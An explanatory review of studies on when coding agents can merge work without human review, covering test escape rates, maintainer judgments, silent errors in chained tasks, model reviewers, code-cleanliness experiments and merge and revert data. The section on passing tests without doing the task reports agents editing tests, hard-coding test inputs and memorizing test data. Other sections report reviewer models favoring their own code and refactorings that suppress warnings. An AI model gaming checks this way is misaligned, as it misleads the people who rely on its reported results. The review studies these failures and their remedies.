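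The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, an escape probability of 16.6% per task. The agent was wrong on 37.8% of tasks, and the original tests missed 44% of those errors (16.6 ÷ 37.8). In the earlier cost example, an agent could skip review only if fewer than about 7% of its tasks ended in an escaped error. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where agents solve far fewer problems, the same method lowered scores by 16.5 points.

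### Patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

A reviewer checks a patch for more than wrong behavior. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models for three SWE-bench projects. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

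The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore scores the models relative to 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers would merge 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke something else. Many were poor code, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. If a gate is meant to catch only errors, poor code isn't an escape, so "about half" overstates the escape rate. But a team that skips review also loses the reviewer's judgment on quality. The cost example included only the benefit of catching errors, so a team that cares about quality should want a lower escape rate before it gives up review.

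METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human developers usually get. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well over a year old. Still, the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments was large. That model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

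### Errors that later work builds on

An escaped error can also cause new ones if the agent's next task depends on the faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. A model wrote each request from tests that the developers had added, which were hidden from the agent. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works on the code left by the previous one. Cuadron and Gupta call a submission that fails the request's hidden tests a silent miss, because nobody tells the agent that it failed.

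They used five settings:

| Setting | What the model works on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Whatever its earlier work left, right or wrong | How far an agent gets alone |
| Agent code and human code | Code that has passed every hidden test, by the agent or by the developers | Whether agents' code is harder to build on |
| Silent continuation | Code containing a silent miss | How an unnoticed error affects the next request |
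| Verified | The same code, after a message that verification failed and one attempt at repair | What an outside check recovers |
| Review | A finished implementation, right or wrong, by an unnamed author | Whether a model can supply that message |

Starting from correct code, agents completed about 95% of single requests. When left alone to work through chains of 20 requests, the ten models finished an average of 51% of chains with every test passing at the end, and 39% without any failure along the way. The 39% is close to the 36% expected if each request independently had a 95% chance of success (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

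When an agent builds on a mistake, the harm appears in later requests. The table gives results for the five models in the silent continuation and verified settings.

| Model | Next request fails after correct work | Next request fails after a silent miss | Same requests fail on the developers' code | Misses repaired after one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 44.6% |
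| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested | 37.4% |

After a silent miss, the next request failed about 18 percentage points more often on average, partly because hard requests tend to come together. When three of the models tried the same requests on the developers' correct code, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra still failed about 13% of the time. The remaining difference could be chance for Fable 5 but not for the other two models. Who wrote the code mattered much less. On code that had passed every hidden test, agents did at most 3.6 points worse with their own work than with the developers'.

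Agents received an outside message that verification had failed, with no other details. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time, compared with 23 to 31% after a failed one. Agents probably repaired the easier errors, which would explain some of that gap. When all ten models received the message after every failed request, average chain completion rose from 51 to 59%. But repairs can also break things, and the share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times.

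These results make early checks more valuable than the cost example suggests, because that example left out the later errors that a missed error causes. Occasional false alarms did little harm, as rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points.

The agents' own tests were a poor substitute for the outside message. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. When their last tests passed, 8.3% of submissions were still silent misses, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Since 59% of the misses came after a passing run, the rate for the remaining submissions was about 9%. The tests may still have helped agents fix errors before submitting, but a passing result is weak evidence that the submitted work is right.

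Two other studies suggest why wrong changes can pass. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote mostly valid tests from specifications, but only two agents had mutation scores above 40%. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests. The simplest evidence that a test can detect the problem is that it fails before the fix and passes after it, and the agent's log contained this evidence for only 8.7% of the patches.

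Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests when Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the code. Some of that gain may come from names and conventions that the tests reveal.

The silent-miss rate also depended on the agent. On the same projects, it ranged from 4.2% for the best model to 12.6% for the worst. If each escape costs 700, the expected loss per task is 29 for the best model and 88 for the worst, while review costs 50. A gate based only on the codebase would have given both agents the same autonomy.

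A team might hope a second model could supply the message. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations. The models could run the code and write tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

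On average the reviewers were right 53% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which looks like the most careful, did about as well as a reviewer that rejected 60% of submissions without reading them would have. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong code and 37 to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also more likely to accept their own correct code, so they seem to favor their own work whether or not it is correct.

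This was a hard test for the reviewers because an agent had already considered the wrong implementations finished. A gate has to catch the same kind of implementation. Generated tests may help a reviewer. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a weak reviewer combined with them caught 10 of 11 faulty changes, but the researchers had only 32 cases and had also used them to design the method.

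Some of the silent misses may not be real errors. A model examined 4,787 failed requests, and a second model re-ran the doubtful ones. Of the 4,787 failures, 795 (17%) were attributed to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or contradicted it. A reviewer that accepted such work would have been right. The projects were small, starting at a median of about 420 lines, and the hidden tests can't show whether users would have been satisfied.

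### Passing the tests without doing the task

Agents can also pass a check without doing the work it is supposed to measure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For the bus company, the instructions might set the fare for a 12-year-old at 5 while a test expects 10. The agents were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeys can't pass, so *ImpossibleBench* counted every pass as cheating.

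GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench-based tasks in which a test had one wrong expected value, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming exercises with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test's input or changed what counted as equal, and a rule against editing tests doesn't prevent either method.

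Real tasks are rarely impossible, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Later studies with solvable tasks found much less cheating. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, most configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job done, and the worst did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked 504 steps by four coding agents and found none in which the agent's version passed its own tests but failed the original ones. If the steps were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%.

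Longer tasks leave more room for code that fits the tests and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined several features were hidden. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and joining separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query.

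Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's score was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

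Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. That is too broad, because an agent can also make an honest mistake when combining two features. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. A gate would let the error through in either case, but the remedies differ. Making tests read-only can stop an agent from rewriting them, but it doesn't help with an honest mistake that no test covers.

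A signal of verifiability can become unreliable even if no agent cheats. Suppose half of a company's codebases have good tests that catch 80% of errors, and the other half have poor tests that catch 30%. At first, 90% of the well-tested codebases and 20% of the others have at least 80% test coverage. In the codebases with at least that much coverage, tests catch 71% of errors on average, more than the 64% required in the cost example.

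The company then lets agents merge their own changes in any codebase with at least 80% coverage. Agents add tests to the remaining codebases until every codebase qualifies, but the new tests check nothing that matters. Tests in qualifying codebases now catch an average of only 55% of errors. The agents did what the company asked, but coverage no longer distinguishes good tests from poor ones. Similar problems can arise if agents write tests based on faulty code or add type exemptions to make a checker pass.

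One remedy is to restrict the agent's access to the checks. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them and solved ordinary tasks about as well as before. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code for particular test inputs. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate to nearly zero, because an agent can't aim for a wrong answer it hasn't seen, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback.

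Fully read-only tests are often impractical. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the tasks asked for new tests, so agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps. A gate can let the agent add tests, run the original ones from a protected copy, and send any change to an existing test to a person. A team can also keep some tests permanently hidden. SpecBench suggests that these hidden tests should combine features rather than repeat the visible tests with different numbers.

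If the gate sets autonomy before the agent starts, using the coverage and checker settings from the last version that a person approved, the agent can't raise its own autonomy during the task. But that earlier score doesn't show whether the new code is tested, so the change itself still needs some check that the agent didn't write.

Letting agents flag a task for a person and end the attempt can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Using a model to look for cheating afterwards was less dependable, catching only 42 to 65% of cases in the SWE-bench tasks.

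### A release gate that didn't run its checks

Good checks don't help if the gate still passes when they fail to run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate for software that looks for certain conditions in sensor data. Two of the gate's checks tested whether the software raised false alarms, and eight tested whether its results were consistent. On one run, neither false-alarm check ran and only six of the consistency checks did, because nobody had set up one of the databases. The gate still passed, in 48 seconds, and the problem went on for about two weeks.

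The gate did what its programmers had told it to do. A simplified version of its rule looks like this:

```
results = [c for c in checks if c.ran]
wrong = [c for c in results if not c.ok]
passed = len(wrong) == 0
```

The first line drops every check that didn't run. If none ran, the gate finds no wrong results and passes. The short run time should have been a warning, but people usually take a fast build as a sign that nothing is wrong.

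The repaired gate compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and had a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. It failed at once on the same six out of eight. Jeon recommends testing any gate with a case in which every check fails to run. A team could do this in minutes, and it is especially worthwhile for an agent's gate because an agent can merge many changes in two weeks.

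The other eight cases vary in importance. In one, backup files had the right size and matched their recorded fingerprints, but nobody could load them. In another, an open-source program accepted a setting for how long to keep stored data but never applied it. Jeon made one of the errors while writing the paper. A safeguard against publishing identifying terms checked each new change but not the project's history, where the terms were still visible.

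Jeon's series is good evidence that a gate can report success without examining anything, and that experienced people can miss it for weeks. It can't show how often this happens, because Jeon didn't record how many systems had no such fault, and most of the cases come from one private project. None of the cases measures what happens when a gate controls an agent.

Jeon also argues that the errors form a pattern because all nine involved mistaking weak evidence for strong, and none involved the reverse. But Jeon was looking for that kind of error, and the reverse is easier to notice because a gate that wrongly blocks a release gets somebody's attention the same day.

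## Codebase measurements and how agents fare in practice

A codebase's score should decide how much an agent may do alone only if agents get fewer wrong changes past the checks in high-scoring codebases than in low-scoring ones. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. Two companies that sell code-quality tools have tested whether tidier code helps agents. Other researchers have tracked whether and how soon GitHub projects merged agents' pull requests, but a project can quickly merge a change that is wrong.

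### Breaking code while tidying it

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeHealth, a score sold by CodeScene, where Borg and Tornhill work. It rates a file from 1 to 10 on how easy the code should be for a person to understand, based on patterns such as deep nesting, duplicated code and functions with too many inputs. A file counts as healthy if it scores at least 9.

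The researchers asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs from programming contests, half of them healthy. Refactoring means improving a program's design without changing what it does. Every program had passed its contest tests beforehand, so if a test failed afterwards, the model had broken the program. The table gives the share of programs each model broke.

| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
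|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 (−1.2 to 4.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 2.7 (−1.6 to 7.1) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 8.6 (6.2 to 10.9) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 11.2 (8.4 to 13.9) |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 10.2 (7.4 to 12.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 15.1 (12.4 to 17.9) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 9.3 (6.6 to 12.0) |

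The five smaller models clearly broke healthy code less often than messy code, by 15 to 31%. For Sonnet and Claude Code, the estimated reductions were 17% and 27%, which is in the same range. These two differences could be due to chance, but each model refactored only 1,000 programs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger models are unaffected by messy code.

Claude Code had a low break rate because it made only small changes, mostly renaming variables and tidying the formatting. Borg and colleagues had stopped it from running commands, so it couldn't test its work as it normally would.

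CodeHealth helps predict how often an agent makes an error, but not how often the checks miss one. If Qwen worked in a codebase whose checks missed 30% of errors, about 5.8% of its refactorings of healthy code and 8.4% of its refactorings of unhealthy code would end in an error that escaped the checks. In the earlier cost example, an agent could skip review when this rate was below about 7%, so Qwen could skip it for healthy code but not for unhealthy code. If the checks missed 10% of errors, it could skip review for both, and if they missed 60%, for neither. A team would therefore have to know the miss rate before it could use the score to decide when to require review.

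CodeHealth is also a weak predictor of breakages in individual files. Borg and colleagues trained simple decision trees to predict breakages from CodeHealth, file length and how predictable the code was to the model. Given one refactoring that broke the program and one that didn't, the trees would rank the broken one as riskier about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They suggest using high CodeHealth as a "soft gate" for AI work. Such a gate could lower the average error rate over many files, but it would be a poor way to choose which changes a person should review.

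### The same program, clean and messy

Contest programs of 60 to 120 lines are unlike most code that agents work on. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) used six pairs of full repositories, each with a cleaner and a messier version of the same program. For three pairs, agents created the messier version from clean code by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents created the cleaner version by cleaning up messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource and measured cleanliness by counting violations of the rules in SonarQube, the company's code analyser. One program, Genie, had 152 violations in its cleaner version and 1,262 in its messier one.

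Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version of the code and ten times on the messier version, for 660 runs in total. Its work passed an average of 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. The agent scored higher on the cleaner version in three of the six pairs and lower in the other three, ranging from 5.0 points higher to 6.5 points lower. Each pair had only five or six tasks on average, so these differences could easily be noise.

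The agent did work differently on cleaner code, returning 34% less often to files it had already edited and reading 7.1% fewer tokens. One task was to change how a program called BCEL displays instructions. The messier version handled them in two functions, each several hundred lines long, while the cleaner version split each function into about ten named parts. The agent could search for the right part by name, and it read 35% fewer tokens. But in a Genie task, cleanup spread the surrounding code over more functions, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

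The 34% may look more impressive than it is, because some of these percentages are based on very small counts. On six control tasks, chosen because their code was the same in both versions, revisits fell by 75%, but the whole difference was three extra readings in one task.

The two experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Borg and colleagues asked models to rewrite messy code in one attempt, without running it. Trivedi and Schmitt asked an agent to add behavior, and it could run the program and reread its edits. For Claude models, neither study found that messy code had a clear effect on whether the work was correct. A capable agent may make up for messy code by reading more, while a weaker model may make more mistakes. Trivedi and Schmitt's data can't confirm the claim about weaker models, because they ran the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 but left it out of the results. It passed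 too few tests for a clean comparison of token use.

A team should also be careful about letting agents improve such a score. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that some refactorings by agents reduced the number of warnings from a code analyser by moving the code or suppressing the warnings, without fixing the underlying problem.

Neither experiment tests whether coverage or strict types help. Trivedi and Schmitt kept coverage equal within each pair so that only cleanliness would differ. The same method would work well for studying coverage. Researchers could give an agent two versions of a program that differ only in their tests, let it work until the visible tests pass, and use hidden tests to count the errors that the visible tests missed.

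### How much depends on the repository

Outside of experiments, agents' results vary widely between repositories. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how long agents' pull requests waited before a person or an automatic rule merged or closed them.

Russo gives an example with two repositories. In one, three pull requests take 1, 2 and 4 hours to settle, and in the other, three take 20, 40 and 80 hours. The variance, or spread, of the six waits comes partly from the difference between the repositories' typical waits and partly from differences among pull requests in the same repository. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, about 88% of the variance lies between the repositories. If the longest wait in each repository were 50 times the shortest instead of 4 times, and the typical waits stayed the same, that share would fall to about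 47%.

The real data came from 26,694 pull requests in 403 public repositories, and half of the variance lay between repositories. Russo accounted for recorded attributes, including the size and type of the change, the agent that made it, whether anyone reviewed or commented on it, and the repository's popularity and main programming language. These explained 41% of the variance between repositories. Of every 100 units of original variance, about 30 remained between repositories and 44 within them, so about two-fifths of the remaining variance lay between repositories (95% interval 25 to 51%).

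Russo had no measure of test coverage or type strictness, so the unexplained part can't be attributed to the quality of each repository's tests. It could also arise because maintainers in some repositories answer faster, or because some developers merge their own agent's work without waiting for anyone.

Repositories also differed more in how long they took to handle agents' pull requests than people's. Across 280 repositories with both, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents. For waits of several hours, being in a repository one standard deviation slower than average multiplied the typical wait by about 2.8 for agents and 2.2 for people. Accounting for team size and continuous integration, which builds and tests each change automatically, barely changed the gap between agents and people. But Russo recorded only whether a repository had continuous integration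 workflows, so one that runs two poor tests would count the same as one that runs 10,000 good ones. Most of Factory's readiness criteria similarly check whether a file or setting exists.

Waiting time is a poor measure of quality, because a project can merge quickly either because its checks are excellent or because nobody reviewed the change. In the dataset Russo used, 58% of the agents' merged pull requests took six minutes or less to merge. In the repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Few projects seem to merge this way as a matter of policy. More than half of 316 repositories had instruction files for agents, but only 7 had a written rule about agents' contributions while agents were submitting them.

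Russo suggests that a trial in the repository where the agent will work might predict later problems better than its benchmark scores, but hasn't tested this. One way to run such a trial is to undo old changes and have the agent make them again. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports that a check rejected 56 of 280 tasks made this way from one project. In 26 of the 56, the old solution was still in the code and the agent needed only to connect it. Most of the 56 had passed an earlier check, which required only that undoing the change made a test fail.

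### What a merge depends on

A merge seems like better evidence than a short wait, because somebody has accepted the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes into that decision, using 1,262 changes in which six agents tried to make software faster or reduce its memory use.

The strongest predictor they found was the share of earlier agent pull requests the repository had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33% of these changes, those that had merged more than about 90% accepted 84%, and those in between accepted 57%. Tests made no detectable difference. Projects accepted 51% of the changes that came with a performance test and 58% of those that changed no tests. A team that gives agents more autonomy based on their approval rate, as some of the published rules do, may mostly be measuring its own habits in merging agent pull requests.

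The agent Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines from the project crewAI. The request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer opened a pull request to delete the same two lines. A colleague approved it seven minutes later, and the developer merged it.

A merge can also come from the same person who launched the agent. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit work through the developer's own account, and that developer also merged the work in 81 to 95% of merged cases, depending on the agent. The owner of an audio-display program merged one Codex change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store the sound's frequencies so that the program wouldn't recalculate them at every zoom, but it never stored them when the program worked from decoded audio.

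Merge rates also depend on what people ask agents to do. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests, reports that projects merged 55% of agents' performance changes and 64% of their bug fixes, but merged documentation and build changes more often. A repository where agents mainly write documentation will therefore tend to have a high merge rate, even if its tests are poor.

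Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged changes themselves. A change met their standard if it cut the program's running time or resource use by at least 5% and matched any specific gain the agent had claimed. Eighteen changes met the standard, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered what the program does in ways their descriptions didn't mention, which is more worrying for a gate. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on an input that the old version had handled. One change replaced a simple search with a faster one that missed an entry if the program had added its entries in descending order. Another, in a system that controls permissions, could block access that a user should have inherited from another role. None of the tests that came with the changes used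 the inputs that exposed these problems.

Qi and colleagues chose 30 merged changes that came with test changes and that they could build and measure. The sample wasn't random, so 14 in 30 isn't an estimate for all merged changes. Although these changes had tests and a project had accepted them, many were wrong in the sense that matters for a gate, like the patches that passed their benchmark tests and then failed stronger ones.

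In ten of these 30 changes, the accompanying tests ran every changed line that affected performance. Eight of those ten missed the standard, compared with four of the other 20. Most of the fully covered changes were tweaks of one to five lines, which are easy to cover and seldom make a program much faster, so the coverage itself surely didn't cause the misses. This shows a problem with setting a coverage threshold for changed lines, because high coverage may mean only that the change is small. The outcome measured here was speed, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether higher coverage helps catch wrong behavior.

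### A project that built up its tests

The KubeStellar developer mentioned earlier built up the project's checks before giving agents more to do. According to CNCF, the developer raised test coverage to 91% and added nightly tests, including ones for performance, accessibility and missing values. Over 82 days, the project accepted about 81% of pull requests. Bug reports from users led to merged fixes in about half an hour.

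The developer credits the checks and says a better model played no part. That may be right, but the developer gives no acceptance rate from before the tests, and other things changed too. For example, the developer wrote the agents a guide covering about 90% of the reasons for rejecting their work, which could raise acceptance even if the tests caught nothing. The developer also both built the system and judged its results, and doesn't report how many merged changes later turned out to be wrong.

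The system also chose its own work, by recording how often the project accepted each kind of change and moving its effort towards the kinds accepted more often. The project accepted 62% of accessibility changes but only 11 of 140 in a category called "operator", so the system stopped working on that category. This is a sensible use of the record, but it raises the overall acceptance rate even if the agents get no better at anything. Both categories also belong to the same codebase, with the same 91% coverage, so a score for the whole codebase could not have predicted the nearly eightfold difference between their acceptance rates.

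Coverage doesn't measure whether a test gives consistent results. One test of dragging and dropping items passed only about 85% of the time, because it sometimes ran before an animation had finished. The result decided whether a change could merge, and the developer found that the test blocked good changes at random and let weak ones through. If a gate required ten such tests, each failing independently, a correct change would pass all ten only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The developer spent three days fixing the test, which made the gate more reliable but needn't have changed the coverage figure.

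### Reverts and later fixes

Problems that appear after a merge are closer to what a gate should predict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, changes that undo earlier ones. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

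These figures are rough. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later commit with a revert-like message changed the file that the pull request had changed most. That commit might have undone something else, and the count misses errors that developers fixed without such a message. The comparison also mixes repositories. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories where agents also worked, but many of the agents' pull requests came from others. Codex's low rate may partly reflect where people use it and what they ask it to do.

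Pull requests in the same repository tend to have similar outcomes, so even a very large sample can contain limited evidence. Russo's sample has 26,694 pull requests from 403 repositories, or about 66 per repository. If two-fifths of the variance in wait time lies between repositories, the sample estimates the average wait about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated pull requests would (26,694 ÷ (1 + 65 × 0.4) ≈ 990).

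Lines in the same repository can change together, and treating them as independent can change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked how soon 854,139 lines of merged code were modified, and analysed the same lines in many reasonable ways. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. When the analyses allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 did, no more than after shuffling the labels at random.

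Modified code isn't necessarily wrong, since developers also change code to extend it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code needed corrective changes at about 1.5 times the rate of human code. When they repeated that design on their own data, the result depended on how they identified corrections. Labels based on searching for words such as "fix", the method used in the Pegatron study of typed and untyped code, agreed poorly with human judgment (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Labels from language models agreed better, at 0.69 to 0.72. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) identifies corrections more carefully, using people and a language model to confirm each apparent follow-up fix.

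No study seems to compare reverts or later defects across codebases with different test coverage or type strictness. Kraishan doesn't split the rates by either measure, although the data cover thousands of repositories. Adding coverage data would take work but looks possible, since Milanese and colleagues ran whole test suites before and after pull requests in their Java study.

Simply comparing their coverage figures with revert rates could give the wrong answer, though. Suppose two projects each merge 100 changes, 10 of them wrong. The first has good nightly tests and monitoring, so it finds and reverts 8. The second finds and reverts 2. Their revert rates are 8% and 2%, so the project with better checks looks four times as bad.

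To avoid this, researchers would have to look equally hard for errors in every project by examining a sample of merged changes, as Qi and colleagues did. If the true error rates were 10% with high coverage and 20% with low coverage, a sample of about 200 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the changes came from many repositories.
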